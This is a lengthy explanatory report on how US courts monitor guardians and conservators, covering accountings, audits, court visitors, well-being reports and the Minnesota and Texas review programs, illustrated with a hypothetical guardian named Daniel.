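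A reviewer can compare an accounting with the plan or with earlier years without any outside documents. If Daniel budgeted $4,000 for repairs and reports spending $13,000, he should explain the difference. New Mexico redesigned its annual report to show three years of income and expenses together, which makes a sudden increase easy to spot. Auditors in Minnesota noticed that spending from one man's account had risen 58% in a year and that some of the charges came from a beachwear shop, the Star Tribune reported. The court replaced the conservator, who was his daughter, and ordered her to repay $24,746. But spending can also jump for honest reasons, such as a failing roof, and comparing years won't show an increase if Daniel takes $9,000 every year from the start.

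Someone could also check the repairs at the house. For example, a court visitor who is already there to see Ruth could check whether the new bathroom was built.

Daniel's final accounting is due when Ruth dies, regains capacity or is given another conservator. It covers the period since his last report and shows what he is handing over. The uniform act requires this report as well as the annual ones, and the estate usually bears the cost. Ruth's heirs or the next conservator have good reason to read it closely, since any missing money would have come to them. Some states let the heirs waive it, so Daniel could waive it himself if he is the only heir. The court also has to know that his job has ended. Boyko and colleagues report that reviewers in Texas found 3,390 guardianships in which the person had died without the court's knowledge.

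### Receiving, adding up and auditing

When a court says it reviews accountings, a clerk may only be checking that each one has arrived, or may also be checking the arithmetic. Boyko and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for work in which a skilled auditor or accountant reconciles the figures with bank statements, invoices and other third-party documents.

Minnesota's counties once did all of these things under the same state rules. Staff in some counties verified receipts, Boyko told the Senate, while others ran adding machine tapes to make sure the amounts matched. An adding machine would have passed Daniel's accounting. The table shows which checks would catch him and three other conservators:

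| What the conservator does | Check that the form arrived | Check the arithmetic | Check the year-end bank balance | Full audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files nothing | caught | nothing to check | nothing to compare | nothing to audit |
| Overstates the closing balance | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Labels personal spending as repairs | missed | missed | missed | probably caught |
| Leaves an account off the inventory | missed | missed | missed | possibly caught |

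Comparing the closing balance with a statement from the bank takes minutes. A court that can't afford audits should at least do that.

A court with limited staff also needs a way to choose which accounts to examine closely. The National Center for State Courts' *Adopting a guardianship review protocol* lists financial warning signs, including late or incomplete accountings, unexpected changes in the value of assets, and missing income such as Social Security or a pension. It also warns about guardians who mix the person's money with their own or transfer assets without authority. The center's *Guardianship review protocol* outlines a checklist for reviewers that covers the conservator's compliance, assets, income, and obligations and expenses.

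Some of these signs are easy to follow up. If Ruth receives Social Security and the accounting shows none, a reviewer can ask for the statements and check whether the benefits reached her account. Boyko's auditors have found cases in which they could not trace the deposits.

But Daniel filed on time, reported all of Ruth's income and kept her money in a separate account, so nothing on his form matches the center's list. An overwhelmed daughter who files six weeks late and forgets to report her father's pension would match two items on it. The center allows for guardians like her by treating frequent calls to the clerk's office and worsening reports as signs that a guardian is struggling, and one purpose of monitoring is to find guardians who need help.

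### Minnesota's central auditors

Minnesota centralized its auditing after a professional conservator exploited clients in three counties. One county had already lost confidence in her but had no reliable way to warn the others. Ramsey County responded in 2005 with an online accounting system that cost about $40,000. The state required accounts to be filed electronically from 2011, and in 2012 it hired Boyko to build a central audit team. Uekert, Pogach and colleagues (2018), in *Conservator Exploitation in Minnesota*, described Minnesota as the only state that required conservators to record and submit every financial transaction through its own software.

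According to the Minnesota Judicial Branch, auditors currently examine every conservator's first annual account, later accounts above $10,000 every four years, and any account that a court refers to them. A separate team reviews smaller accounts, and larger ones in the years between audits, by comparing the entries with financial statements. Auditing the first account also teaches new conservators what records to keep.

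Boyko put the average audit at eight hours. A tidy account takes about one hour, and a very complicated one takes more than 40. In 2015, the program estimated that it received 135 new audits a month and that its staff could complete 100. At that rate, the backlog would have grown by 420 a year, and the program asked for two more full-time auditors.

Hurme and Robinson report that courts elsewhere pay for monitoring with money from legislatures, counties and filing fees, or by charging the estate. New Mexico's courts used a one-time appropriation to have the State Auditor examine conservators' reports, and the legislature then funded three full-time positions.

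Minnesota auditors give each account a rating. Boyko reported the results for January to October 2016:

| Auditor's finding | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| No issues | 17% |
| Minor errors, such as expenses in the wrong category | 48% |
| Several accounting problems, but no concern about loss or misuse | 23% |
| Concern about loss, or improper loans, spending or mixing of funds | 12% |

The minor errors include changing transaction figures to make an account balance. The Ramsey County system blocked any account that didn't balance, and a rule like that gives a confused conservator a reason to change the figures.

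The most serious rating covers loans from the person's money, spending without a judge's required approval, and spending that wasn't in the person's interest. It doesn't prove theft. In one case, an elderly man in a nursing home was apparently paying for nail salons and women's clothes. In another, a conservator bought a Ford F-150 truck with expensive accessories for a nursing home resident who had no driver's license.

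Some of the findings are more debatable. Auditors questioned hundreds of dollars spent on candy for someone in a group home. The purchases might have been a cover for other spending, or the person might have wanted the candy. The Kansas Judicial Council notes that the uniform act gives more weight to the person's own past and present preferences than older laws did, but an auditor can't determine from an invoice whether the person enjoyed the candy.

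The 12% is still much closer to a rate of wrongdoing than anything in GAO's reports, because Minnesota audits first accounts even when no one has complained. It may be too high for all conservatorships, since new conservators make more mistakes and courts refer accounts that already worry them. It may also be too low, since auditors can't find every hidden account. In two other sets of Minnesota audits, of 1,302 and 680 accounts, Boyko and colleagues found that about 8% received the most serious rating. Overall, roughly one audited account in ten gave auditors reason to worry about the person's money.

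Some conservators returned money soon after receiving notice of an audit, so the notice alone can have an effect. No one knows how many others took no money because they expected an audit.

Other states found the system hard to copy. Five sites joined a National Center for State Courts project to adapt Minnesota's software. Iowa's courts used Linux, while Minnesota had written its program for Microsoft systems. Indiana had to go through the code because its statutes used different terms, and Texas decided to build its own. Boyko and colleagues concluded that most state courts weren't ready for software on this scale, partly because they still had trouble counting their active cases.

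### Software that flags suspicious accounts

Each audit takes eight hours, so it would help a great deal to know which accounts to audit first. Minnesota's software originally flagged accounts using rules based on expert opinion and anecdote. The auditors didn't find the flags valuable, so they ignored them and relied on their own experience, watching for signs such as high shopping bills or too many restaurant meals.

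To find better rules, researchers at the National Center for State Courts searched 1,302 completed audits for patterns in the conservators' entries that could predict the most serious rating. From nearly 300 fields of information, they derived about 60 possible predictors, which they narrowed to 12. They then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on half of the audits and tested it on the other 651. It identified 42 of the 53 accounts with the most serious rating, or 79%.

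Even fairly accurate software produces many false alarms when the problem it screens for is uncommon. Suppose 80 of 1,000 accounts deserve the most serious rating, and the software flags 79% of them along with a fifth of the others (the false alarm rate is invented for illustration). It would flag 63 accounts correctly and 184 incorrectly. A court that audited only those 247 accounts would do about three-quarters fewer audits, but it would miss 17 of the 80 most serious accounts.

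The researchers then turned the patterns into ten simpler indicators that courts could build into their own systems. These included round-number transactions, the number of bank accounts, the conservator's fees, and spending on vehicles, clothing, restaurants and hobbies. Boyko told the Senate that the indicators "predictably identify" accounts that would receive the most serious rating, and that Minnesota would test them over the following 12 months.

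The indicators failed when the researchers tested them on 680 new audits. Accounts with more problems did tend to set off more flags, but the average number of flags was highest for accounts with several bookkeeping problems and no concern about loss. The indicators could pick out messy accounts, but they couldn't distinguish the ones in which money might be missing. The researchers advised against programming them into Minnesota's system or any other state's.

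One problem was that conservators entered the data themselves and did so inconsistently. One might enter Social Security payments monthly, another quarterly and another once a year. The original data also covered only 17 months, so the researchers couldn't see how a conservator's spending changed over time. They suggested that future work compare each account with its own earlier years instead of with other people's accounts.

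Better statistics won't help much if the conservator chooses how to label the expenses. Daniel entered his credit card bill as home repairs, so the software would analyze it as home repairs even if every charge was for restaurant meals or car payments, two of the things the indicators were meant to detect.

Boyko and colleagues also described Rapid Response, a planned two-year project to be tested at two sites, which would avoid some of this problem. An outside service would monitor the financial accounts, machine learning would identify anomalies, and the court would receive an alert. If the service worked from the bank's records, Daniel's payment would appear under the name of the credit card company, whatever he called it in his accounting. The court could also learn of the payment soon afterward instead of at the end of the year. If he withdrew cash, the alert would show the amount, but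 someone would still have to ask him what he did with it.

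## Checking on the person: well-being reports and court visitors

An accounting can be honest and complete even if the person it covers is going hungry. Suppose Daniel, as Ruth's guardian, pays a home care agency $28,000 a year. The accounting lists the payments and the bank statements confirm them, but a judge can't tell from either whether the aides turn up. If Daniel cancels the aides to save money, Ruth's closing balance rises, which can look like careful management in the accounting.

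Accounts don't reveal isolation, because it costs nothing. Daniel could tell Ruth's sister to stop visiting without changing a single figure. Accounts also can't show that a guardianship should end. Confusion sometimes comes from an infection or a bad mix of drugs and clears up with treatment, but Ruth's bills might look much the same before and after. Many guardians control no property, so they have no accounts for a court to examine.

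To find out about Ruth herself, a court can ask Daniel, or it can send someone to see her.

### What the guardian writes

Courts require the guardian to file a well-being report, usually once a year. It covers the person's condition and care, and the guardian's significant actions and expenses, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Monitoring Guardianships*. On the State Bar of South Dakota's *Guardian's Annual Report*, a blank form, Daniel would describe Ruth's mental, physical and social condition, her living arrangements, the services she received and his own visits. He would also give his opinion of whether her care is adequate, so he would be evaluating his own work as guardian.

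A court can check an accounting against bank records, but it has no comparable record of Ruth's health. Someone has to call her doctor or visit her. The District of Columbia lawyer in GAO's 2010 report told the court that her homeless client preferred shelters. Nobody could have tested that claim without finding the woman and asking her.

Even honest guardians get things wrong. Daniel may visit only on Sunday mornings, when Ruth is at her best. *Applying a Bill of Rights for People Under Guardianship in Rural Areas* (Teaster and Shealy, 2023) examined all new adult guardianships in one rural Virginia jurisdiction over three years. No guardian's report indicated any improvement in the adult's mental or physical health. The reports may have been accurate, since the most common conditions were dementia and intellectual disability, which rarely go away. But if someone did recover, the judge didn't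 learn of it from the guardian's report.

The reports still have some value, because Daniel has to find out how Ruth is doing before he can describe it, and the court can later hold a false statement against him. Other people may also be able to correct him. The North Dakota Courts' *Read Before Filling Out the Guardianship Annual Report* explains that the report is meant to inform the adult and other interested persons as well as the court. The report comes with a notice that the adult may ask at any time to change, limit or end the guardianship. If Ruth's sister read that Ruth "sees family often", she could object.

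A reviewer can catch some problems just by reading the guardian's report. The National Center for State Courts suggests asking whether this year's report is identical to last year's, whether it covers the person's mental, physical and social condition, and whether the guardianship is still appropriate. An identical report suggests that the guardian copied the old one, though it doesn't prove neglect.

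Reviewers also need a report to read, but when the Associated Press examined 2,200 randomly selected guardianship files in 1987, only 16% contained a report on the person's condition. *Patterns of Court Monitoring of Guardianship Practice in Iowa* (Swenson, 2020) examined a random sample of open cases across the state's 99 counties. In over half, the guardian had missed at least one deadline for required medical documentation, and in a third, the guardian had missed one within the previous two years.

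### Forms that omit the useful questions

In *Seize the Data*, published online in 2024, Tompkins, Connors and Robinson compared states' annual report forms with the Standards of Practice of the National Guardianship Association, a professional body for guardians, and recorded what was missing from the forms. According to *The Missing Numbers*, an advocacy essay about guardianship data, the comparison covered 43 states and 25 standards.

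Most states weren't collecting thorough information about the adults, their guardians or the relationship between the two. That relationship matters for detecting isolation, because if a form has no question about how often Daniel sees Ruth, he can leave the subject out without lying.

Many forms also had confusing questions and required a reading level above the national average. Most guardians have no professional training, so some bad reports probably come from guardians who didn't understand the questions.

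The researchers favored a model form in simpler language. *The Missing Numbers* supports that work but objects that guardians would still be reporting on themselves, and that the association behind the standards represents guardians rather than the people in their care. The objection is sound, although specific questions make evasion harder. A guardian asked "Who visited her in the past month?" has to give names, and someone can call those people. The researchers studied blank forms, so their work can't show how truthfully guardians complete them or whether judges read the answers.

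### Before the appointment and after it

One of a court visitor's two jobs is to help the judge decide, before any appointment, whether Ruth needs a guardian. In Utah, the visitor can investigate her wishes and condition, check whether she can attend the hearing, and consider whether a more limited guardianship would protect her, according to the Utah Judiciary's *Court Visitor Program*.

After the appointment, the visitor looks at her housing, medical care, relationships and money to see whether she still needs the guardianship and whether Daniel is still the right guardian. The visitor couldn't have learned this on the earlier visit, because Daniel didn't yet have any power to misuse. A court that sends a visitor before every hearing could still fail to send one after the appointment.

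Under the California statute printed by FindLaw, if a person is already under a temporary conservatorship, the investigator must visit them a second time before reporting on the petition for a general one. The investigator must also describe how the temporary conservatorship has affected the person, which gives the judge some evidence of what life under a conservator is like for them.

### A follow-up visit

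In Utah, anyone can request a court visitor, including the person under guardianship, but a judge must approve the request. A judge can also order a visit without a request. Relying on requests can miss the most isolated people, who are the least likely to have someone who will make one.

Other courts visit on a schedule or sort cases by risk. The National Center for State Courts describes one arrangement, based on Maricopa County, Arizona, in which low-risk cases get a telephone interview every two years and moderate-risk cases get a visit every year. The highest-risk cases may get an audit or a forensic investigation.

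Once the judge approves, Utah's program sets the scope of the investigation and prepares an order for the judge to sign. The order authorizes the visitor to begin, lists the people to interview and records to review, and may include questions from the judge.

The visitor should talk to Ruth alone. Daniel will still be there after the visitor leaves, so if he is in the room, she may look to him before answering or say that everything is fine. The visitor can ask who comes to see her, what she did yesterday, whether anything frightens her and what she would change. If Ruth can no longer answer, the visitor has to rely more on observation and on the people who care for her.

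Next the visitor looks around the house to check that there is food in the refrigerator, that Ruth's bedroom is warm, and that she can reach the bathroom safely. A locked door or an unopened box of pills is worth asking about.

The visitor then compares what she found with Daniel's report. Suppose he wrote that aides come five days a week and that Ruth sees her family often. The agency tells the visitor that aides have come three days a week since March, and Ruth's sister says Daniel turned her away twice. Both differences may have innocent explanations, since the agency may be short of staff and the sister may have been pressing Ruth for money. So the visitor also has to ask Daniel, and her report needs to separate what she saw from what people told her.

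The visitor can't remove Daniel or order more care. She reports to the judge, who might leave things as they are, get Daniel some help, hold a hearing or consider restoring some of Ruth's rights.

### Paid investigators and volunteers

California's investigators work for the superior court, and state law requires them to have relevant training or experience. A 2021 bill also required them to gather and review medical reports before reporting on a petition for general conservatorship, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis.

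A statutory duty to visit doesn't guarantee that a visit happens. When the legislature expanded investigators' duties in 2006, it didn't require courts to perform the new ones until it appropriated money for them. *Capacity Assessments by Court Investigators*, a critical paper from the Spectrum Institute, an advocacy group, contends that what investigators do differs greatly from what the law requires. Better evidence should arrive soon.

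California has commissioned a study of at least 2,000 conservatorship files, according to the California Elder Justice Coalition's *Conservatorship Study*. The study must report how many supervised conservatorships received an investigation, with separate figures for professional and nonprofessional conservators. The report was originally due by January 1, 2023. It is now due by January 1, 2027, and court staff are reviewing a draft, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Conservatorship*. The caseload figures will come from fiscal year 2018–2019, so they will be more than seven years old when legislators see them.

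Utah relies on volunteer court visitors. The Utah Judiciary reports "dozens" of trained visitors around the state but doesn't say how many visits they make. Stark County, Ohio, also has a volunteer program, Court Angel, one of several that speakers presented in the National Center for State Courts' *A closer look*.

Volunteers still need paid staff to recruit and train them and to prepare the orders. The Utah Judiciary's *WINGS History* (2022) records how hard it was to pay for that staff. The program started in 2011 with a three-year grant of $270,000, or $90,000 a year. A 2015 request for $174,300 to make two positions permanent failed, as did requests in 2016 and 2017, and the program kept running on grants and one-time court money of about $160,000 a year. The legislature funded two permanent positions in 2018 and a third in 2022.

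At the 2015 cost per position, three positions would cost about $261,000 a year. That would be about $870 a visit if the program made 300 visits, or $261 if it made 1,000. Both visit counts are invented, and the true cost per visit would be lower because the staff also run two other guardianship programs. Without a published count of visits, nobody outside the program can say whether volunteers are good value.

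### How often anyone visits

The best national evidence on visits comes from the 2020 survey of guardians, judges and others, which was not a representative sample. Robinson, Trescher and Hamilton (2021), in *Adult Guardianship Monitoring*, reported who visits or contacts the adult once a guardian is in place:

| Visits after appointment | All respondents | Judges and court administrators |
|---|---|---|
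| No one visits | 39% | 40% |
| Court staff, as needed | 15% | 25% |
| Court staff, regularly | 13% | 14% |
| Special master or guardian ad litem, as needed | 11% | 18% |
| Special master or guardian ad litem, regularly | 3% | 0% |
| Volunteers, as needed | 4% | 4% |
| Volunteers, regularly | 2% | 4% |
| Don't know | 11% | 4% |

(A special master or guardian ad litem is someone the court appoints in a particular case to investigate or to look after a person's interests.) Courts usually ask the guardian how the person is, but much less often check the answer. Of the respondents, 83.5% said that guardians had to give the court a well-being report every year, while at most 18% reported regular visits by anybody.

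Robinson and colleagues suspected that people from better-run courts were more likely to answer the survey. If so, visits are rarer than the table shows. Judges and administrators generally described more active courts than other respondents did. For example, 63% of them said a court investigator reviewed well-being reports, compared with 33% of all respondents. But they were as likely as everyone else to say that no one visits, which makes the figure for no visits more believable.

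Respondents described yearly visits by investigators in Wisconsin and California, and a visit as part of a review every three years in Alaska. In Maryland, a board of volunteers reviews public guardianships every two years. Only 9% of respondents said their court regularly held hearings on whether a guardianship should continue, and 42% said it held them only on request. Without a visit or a hearing, a person who has recovered may have to ask the court herself to end the guardianship.

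The Fourth National Guardianship Summit, a 2021 conference on reform, recommended periodic visits, verification of guardians' reports and a yearly in-person court review, according to the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment*. The National Probate Court Standards, as Hurme and Robinson summarize them, are less demanding. They say courts should independently investigate the person's well-being "as needed", which allows a court to justify never visiting by claiming it saw no need.

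### Objections to visits

A volunteer may miss things that a nurse would notice, such as the early signs of a pressure sore, or mistake an untidy house for neglect. Utah interviews applicants, trains them and gives them a report template. If someone asks the court to appoint a named visitor from outside the program, that visitor must have training in law, nursing or social work, but the program's own volunteers come from "a variety of backgrounds". That seems reasonable for a first look, since volunteers don't need a degree to see that Ruth has no food, as long as they can pass medical or financial questions to someone qualified.

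Visits are also intrusive. Ruth never asked for a stranger to inspect her bedroom and write about her health for a court file, and a mother who has cared for her disabled son for 30 years may find the inspection insulting. These are good reasons to keep visits short and limit what goes in the report, but weaker reasons to skip visits, because the court has already taken away some of the person's rights and is responsible for what happens next.

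A telephone or video interview is cheaper and less intrusive, but the visitor can't be sure who else is in the room. When Utah moved its visits online during the pandemic, a visitor raised concerns about privacy and undue influence. In response, the program added recording restrictions and stronger confidentiality language to the court's orders. These terms can discourage Daniel from recording the call, but the visitor still can't tell whether he is listening from the hallway.

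If Daniel knows the visitor is coming on Tuesday, he can fill the refrigerator on Monday and tell Ruth what to say. An unannounced visit makes this harder, but the visitor may find nobody home, and a stranger at the door can frighten someone with dementia. A compromise is to announce a two-week window instead of a specific day. The visitor can also ask about things Daniel can't fix overnight, such as Ruth's weight over the past year or when her friends last saw her. Talking to the aides and neighbors would help too, since Daniel is less likely to have coached all of them.

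The visitor's report can help Ruth only if someone reads it. Since November 2020, a Utah rule has required the program to send each report with a request for a decision, which puts it on the court's tracking system, and judges have 60 days to review it and make findings. A visitor who finds Ruth in danger needs a faster route. California has one for temporary conservatorships, where an investigator who thinks the conservatorship is inappropriate must send the court a written report within two court days, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Probate Code*. But that deadline applies to the investigator, not the judge, and it also depends on funding from the legislature.

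## Why much court monitoring exists only on paper

In 1987, the Associated Press examined 2,200 guardianship files chosen at random from courts across the country. Of these, 48% were missing at least one annual accounting, and 13% contained only the papers that opened the case. If Ruth's file had been in that 13%, a judge could have seen that she had a guardian, but not whether he had sold her house or whether she was still alive.

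The 48% counts a guardian who skipped one accounting in ten years the same as one who never filed any, so it isn't the share of accountings that were missing. It was still bad enough to start a long run of reforms, which *Guardian Accountability Then and Now* (Hurme and Wood, 2002) describes. In 1988 the American Bar Association brought together 38 judges, lawyers, doctors and others, and adopted their recommendations on monitoring. National standards for probate courts followed in 1993, and a 1997 predecessor of the current uniform act included a section on monitoring. Many states rewrote their rules on bonds, accountings and penalties. AARP, the organization for older Americans, spent seven years supporting volunteer monitors in 53 courts.

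By 2001, newspapers in Denver, Detroit, Phoenix and New York were again running stories about unsupervised guardians. Hurme and Wood suspected that practice was lagging behind the new rules, and quoted an expert who had told the Associated Press, "There's the way it should be, and there's the way it is." They admitted having little data, and a few newspaper investigations can't show whether the files were more complete than in 1987.

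### Asking the people on the mailing list

For the National Center for State Courts' 2020 survey, Robinson and colleagues asked people who work with guardianships to describe what actually happened in the court they knew best. They emailed the survey to professional networks and mailing lists and kept it open for about eight weeks. The 544 responses came from 46 states and the District of Columbia. A third were from guardians or conservators, 18% from adult protective services staff, and about 17% from judges and court administrators.

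California, Virginia, Oregon, Wisconsin and Florida supplied 219 of the responses, or 40%, while 17 states supplied fewer than five each and four supplied none. Nobody knows how many people received the survey, so its response rate cannot be calculated.

A survey of volunteers can easily make courts look better than they are. Suppose that 20 courts out of 100 monitor guardians well. Somebody answers the survey at 60% of those courts, because they have monitoring staff who belong to the right mailing lists. At the other 80 courts, where a clerk handles guardianships between traffic cases, somebody answers at only 15%. The survey then hears from 12 good courts and 12 poor ones, and half the courts appear to monitor well when only a fifth do. (The numbers are invented.)

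Family guardians, who may have had the least help from the court, were also hard to reach. Responses from adult protective services staff may have skewed the results the other way, since these staff tend to see the guardianships that have gone wrong.

Many respondents reported a shortage of money:

| Funding for monitoring | All respondents | Judges and court administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 11% | 20% |
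| Some available | 14% | 15% |
| Unavailable or clearly insufficient | 33% | 45% |
| Other answer | 6% | 10% |
| Don't know | 35% | 11% |

Judges and administrators were more likely than other respondents to say that funding was unavailable or clearly insufficient, mainly because more of them knew the answer. Among those who knew, about half of each group said so. Overall, 33% of respondents said so in 2020, down from 43% in a similar survey in 2005. The drop might be an improvement, or it might only mean that more of the 2020 respondents didn't know what their court spent. One of them reported that a court had recently resumed requiring annual accountings after stopping for budgetary reasons.

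Courts had made clearer progress in using technology to identify late filings, though this helps only if someone then follows up with the guardian. In 2005, a third of respondents said their court used technology this way. By 2020, 42% of all respondents and 81% of judges and administrators said so.

### Texas opens the files

Texas has much better evidence, because state employees there read the files. The legislature voted in 2017 to expand a small pilot program, but Governor Greg Abbott vetoed the bill. Two bills passed in 2019 created the current program within the state's Office of Court Administration. By the end of fiscal 2025, its compliance specialists had completed a first review of every guardianship in 249 of the state's 254 counties.

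A review starts with a list of guardianships from the court and its clerk. A specialist records whether each file contains the inventory, annual reports, accountings and a bond. She also looks for signs of neglect or theft, identifies cases the court should close, and sometimes finds guardianships missing from the clerk's list. The judge and clerk then receive a report on what needs fixing, with urgent cases marked.

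The program also audits the finances of some estates. The audit covers the two most recent accountings and, in older cases, follows the assets through the life of the guardianship. The specialists can't order a judge to do anything, but if the office believes a judge's response to a report, or failure to respond, amounts to misconduct, its director may notify the State Commission on Judicial Conduct.

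The Texas Office of Court Administration's *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* covers 7,590 cases. Specialists recommended closing 2,921 of them, which left 4,669 active. Of these, 1,569 (34%) did not comply with the reporting rules. Annual reports were missing in 23% of cases, accountings in 40% and inventories in 41%. The last two figures are higher than the overall 34%, presumably because the office calculated them only for guardianships that involve an estate.

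In the cases with no inventory, an auditor who turned up tomorrow would first have to work out what the person used to own.

The 34% isn't a rate for the whole state. About 88% of the files came from return visits to 22 counties that had ranked among the worst on their first review. Earlier figures come from the Texas Office of Court Administration's *Texas Guardianship Compliance FY 2022* and, for fiscal 2024, the Texas Office of Court Administration's *Annual Report of the Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program*:

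| Fiscal year | Cases reviewed | Out of compliance | As a share of active cases | Deaths discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13,373 | 3,349 | 34% | 1,434 |
| 2024 | 6,038 | 707 | 16% | 182 |
| 2025 | 7,590 | 1,569 | 34% | 474 |

Texas guardians appeared to improve in 2024 and then get worse because the specialists went to different counties each year. They went to 106 counties in 2022, seven in 2024 (including two with specialized probate courts), and mostly the worst-ranked counties in 2025. In the 2022 counts, active cases and cases recommended for closing add up to 3,457 more than the number reviewed, so the program probably counted some files as both.

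The return visits are a better test because they compare the same counties at two dates. The Texas Office of Court Administration reports that compliance scores improved by an average of 11%. In Bell County, the number of cases out of compliance fell from 272 to 35. But Bowie County was among the ten most improved counties even though its number fell only from 132 to 128. The dozen counties that missed the list must have improved even less, or got worse.

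A county can also lower its count by closing dead cases, even if no more guardians file. On these return visits, specialists recommended closing 41% of the files they saw, although all of the counties had already been through a full review.

Counties' own reports are more favorable. The program asked seven other counties what they had done in the 180 days after their first review. Five replied and reported that they had dealt with 94% of the recommended closures. That may well be true, but confirming it would require a return visit.

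Some of the worst files were complete. In 2022, specialists found approved annual reports showing that a person's co-guardians had not visited in 31 years. In another file, they found approval to spend the person's money on the guardian's divorce and a new roof. One woman had been under guardianship since 1994, although her only recorded incapacity was that she couldn't lift heavy objects. No court had ever heard a 2010 application to restore another person's rights. The co-guardians' reports would have passed a checklist because they had been filed and approved, but it is hard to believe that anybody had read them.

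Reading a court file rarely uncovers theft, though. The Texas Office of Court Administration listed 20 concerns about fraud or exploitation in 2022, along with three that it had corroborated, from more than 13,000 cases. Minnesota's auditors, who check conservators' accounts against bank statements, had serious concerns about roughly one account in ten. The two groups of cases differ, and Minnesota's category includes much that isn't theft. But much of the gap probably comes from the records reviewed, since a court file mostly contains what the guardian chose to put in it.

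### Minnesota watches the money more closely than the person

Minnesota's audits of conservators are among the most thorough in the country. Its oversight of guardians, who decide where people live and what medical care they get, is far weaker, according to *Guardianship of Adults* (Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor, April 2025). The evaluation covered only private guardians and excluded conservatorships, so its criticisms don't apply to the central team that audits conservators' accounts.

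The evaluators read the court files of 62 guardianships, which contained 260 well-being reports. Guardians filed 74 of them on time. Every report was on time in only eight cases, and none was on time in half of the cases. The median late report arrived 41 days after it was due, and the latest arrived 785 days after.

Few guardians faced consequences for late reports. Minnesota law requires the court to order a guardian to appear and explain once a report is 60 days late, but courts did so for only eight of the 50 reports that were that late. For 25 reports more than a month overdue, court staff never contacted the guardian. Only one guardian in the 62 cases lost the position because of poor performance.

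Sixty-two is a small sample for a state with an estimated 30,400 adults under private guardianship. That estimate is itself unreliable, because the courts couldn't give the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor a reliable list of the adults or their guardians. When the courts wrote to guardians about a change in the reporting rules, they had the wrong address for hundreds of them. Some files name a guardianship company instead of a person, so a judge can't tell from the file who, if anyone, is looking after the adult.

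When a report does arrive, court staff check that it is complete and send it to a judge if they find one of a few warning signs, such as contact less than once a month or a year without medical care. Many reports contain little useful information. Some guardians described the person's condition as "No changes" or "happy", and others left it blank. One judge told the evaluators that the main value of a report was that the guardian had managed to file it: "That way you at least know people are still alive."

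Suppose Daniel stopped Ruth's sister from visiting. In Minnesota he would have to notify the court in writing. Court staff have instructions for processing his notice, but nobody has to decide whether the ban is lawful. Court officials considered having judges review every notice and decided it wasn't feasible. To challenge the ban, Ruth or her sister would have to petition the court. One Minnesota woman's sister died before the court let them meet again.

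So the courts mostly wait for somebody to complain. The state court administrator's office opened a formal complaint process in July 2022 and received 245 complaints about guardianships in just under two years, fewer than one for every 100 adults under private guardianship. Federal grants help pay for the process, which had a backlog by 2025. Unhappy people can't be relied on to complain, so the low rate isn't reassuring. A judge told the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor that adults who can't speak, or have no family or friends, are very vulnerable under this system.

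### The judges' reply

In a letter printed with the evaluation, Minnesota's chief justice and state court administrator agreed with many of the recommendations, including mandatory training for guardians, but disputed several others.

State law requires a report every year but doesn't name a day, so they treat a report as timely if it arrives within 30 days of the anniversary of the appointment. This raises the share of on-time reports in the sample from 28% to 55%. They also noted that most of the evidence predates June 2023, when every judicial district set up a dedicated team to chase and review reports. Both points are fair. The figures partly describe a system that Minnesota had already begun to change, although 45% late or missing would still be a poor result.

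They also argued that much of this isn't a court's job. A judge has to stay neutral and rule on the evidence the parties bring, and may not investigate. Setting standards for guardians is up to the legislature. Regular reviews of each guardianship, perhaps every three to five years, could be worthwhile, but they would need a new law and substantial extra money.

The argument about money is hard to dispute. The argument about neutrality is weaker, because Minnesota has solved that problem for conservators. Its central auditors investigate the accounts, file their findings with the court and testify if necessary, and the judge can still disagree with them. Someone could check on Ruth's care in the same way. Also, a court that has given one adult power over another can't be neutral about whether its order is working, at least if the parens patriae theory of guardianship is right.

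### Why the rules don't carry themselves out

Courts are designed to finish cases, and they rely on the parties to report problems. After a guardian is appointed, there is often nobody left to do that, so the court has to look for problems itself, which it does in few other kinds of case. A Minnesota court employee told the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor that it was not the judicial branch's "duty to go look for issues", a view that is correct for most of what courts do.

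Guardianship is also a small part of nearly every judge's work. Minnesota's courts estimated that guardianships and conservatorships together need the time of 4.5 full-time judges, but 242 judges and referees presided over at least one guardianship hearing between January 2023 and May 2024 (referees hear cases subject to a judge's approval). A judge or referee who sees a few of these cases a year has little chance to learn what a suspicious report looks like.

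Poor records make monitoring harder. A guardianship can outlast several clerks and computer systems. In Robinson and colleagues' 2020 survey, only 53% of judges and court administrators said their court's data included the date of death, and only 67% said it included whether reports had been received. In GAO's 2004 survey, most courts were unable or unwilling to say how many guardianships they had.

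If a clerk has 1,000 open guardianships on her list and the proportions from the 2025 Texas closures apply, about 385 of them should be closed. The court sends reminders to people who are no longer guardians and gets no reports back. The clerk can't easily tell whether a guardian is ignoring the court or the person under guardianship died years ago.

Then there is the shortage of people to do the checking. Texas offers a rough test of how much they matter. The law requires its 25 statutory probate courts, in 12 counties, to employ an auditor and an investigator along with two other support staff. The county courts that handle guardianship in the other 242 counties have no such staff. The share of active cases out of compliance was:

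| Fiscal year | County courts | Statutory probate courts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 34% | 17% |
| 2024 | 28% | 9% |
| 2025, first reviews only | 21% | 26% |

The probate courts did much better in the first two years and slightly worse in 2025, but the 2025 row compares only one court with one other, so it shouldn't count for much. The Texas Office of Court Administration credits the support staff for the difference. That is plausible, but judges in a specialized court also know more about guardianship, and the figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

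In Minnesota, 17 people work in the central unit that checks about 6,600 conservators' accounts a year. For guardians' well-being reports, the courts have 55 employees in ten districts who spend at least some of their time on the job. The courts put their 2024 spending on these teams, the complaint process and the management of a federal grant at $2.7 million. The court system received more than $470 million from the state that year. (The $2.7 million leaves out judges' salaries and routine clerical work.)

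Guardians often don't know what the court requires of them. In a 1990 survey of 197 guardianship practitioners, 95 named lack of training as a serious problem, according to Hurme and Wood. Thirty-five years later, Minnesota still required no training and only encouraged guardians to watch a 23-minute video. Some called the court in surprise after learning that they were late with a report they had never heard of. Preventing many of these late reports would cost a court less than pursuing them.

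### Sorting cases by risk

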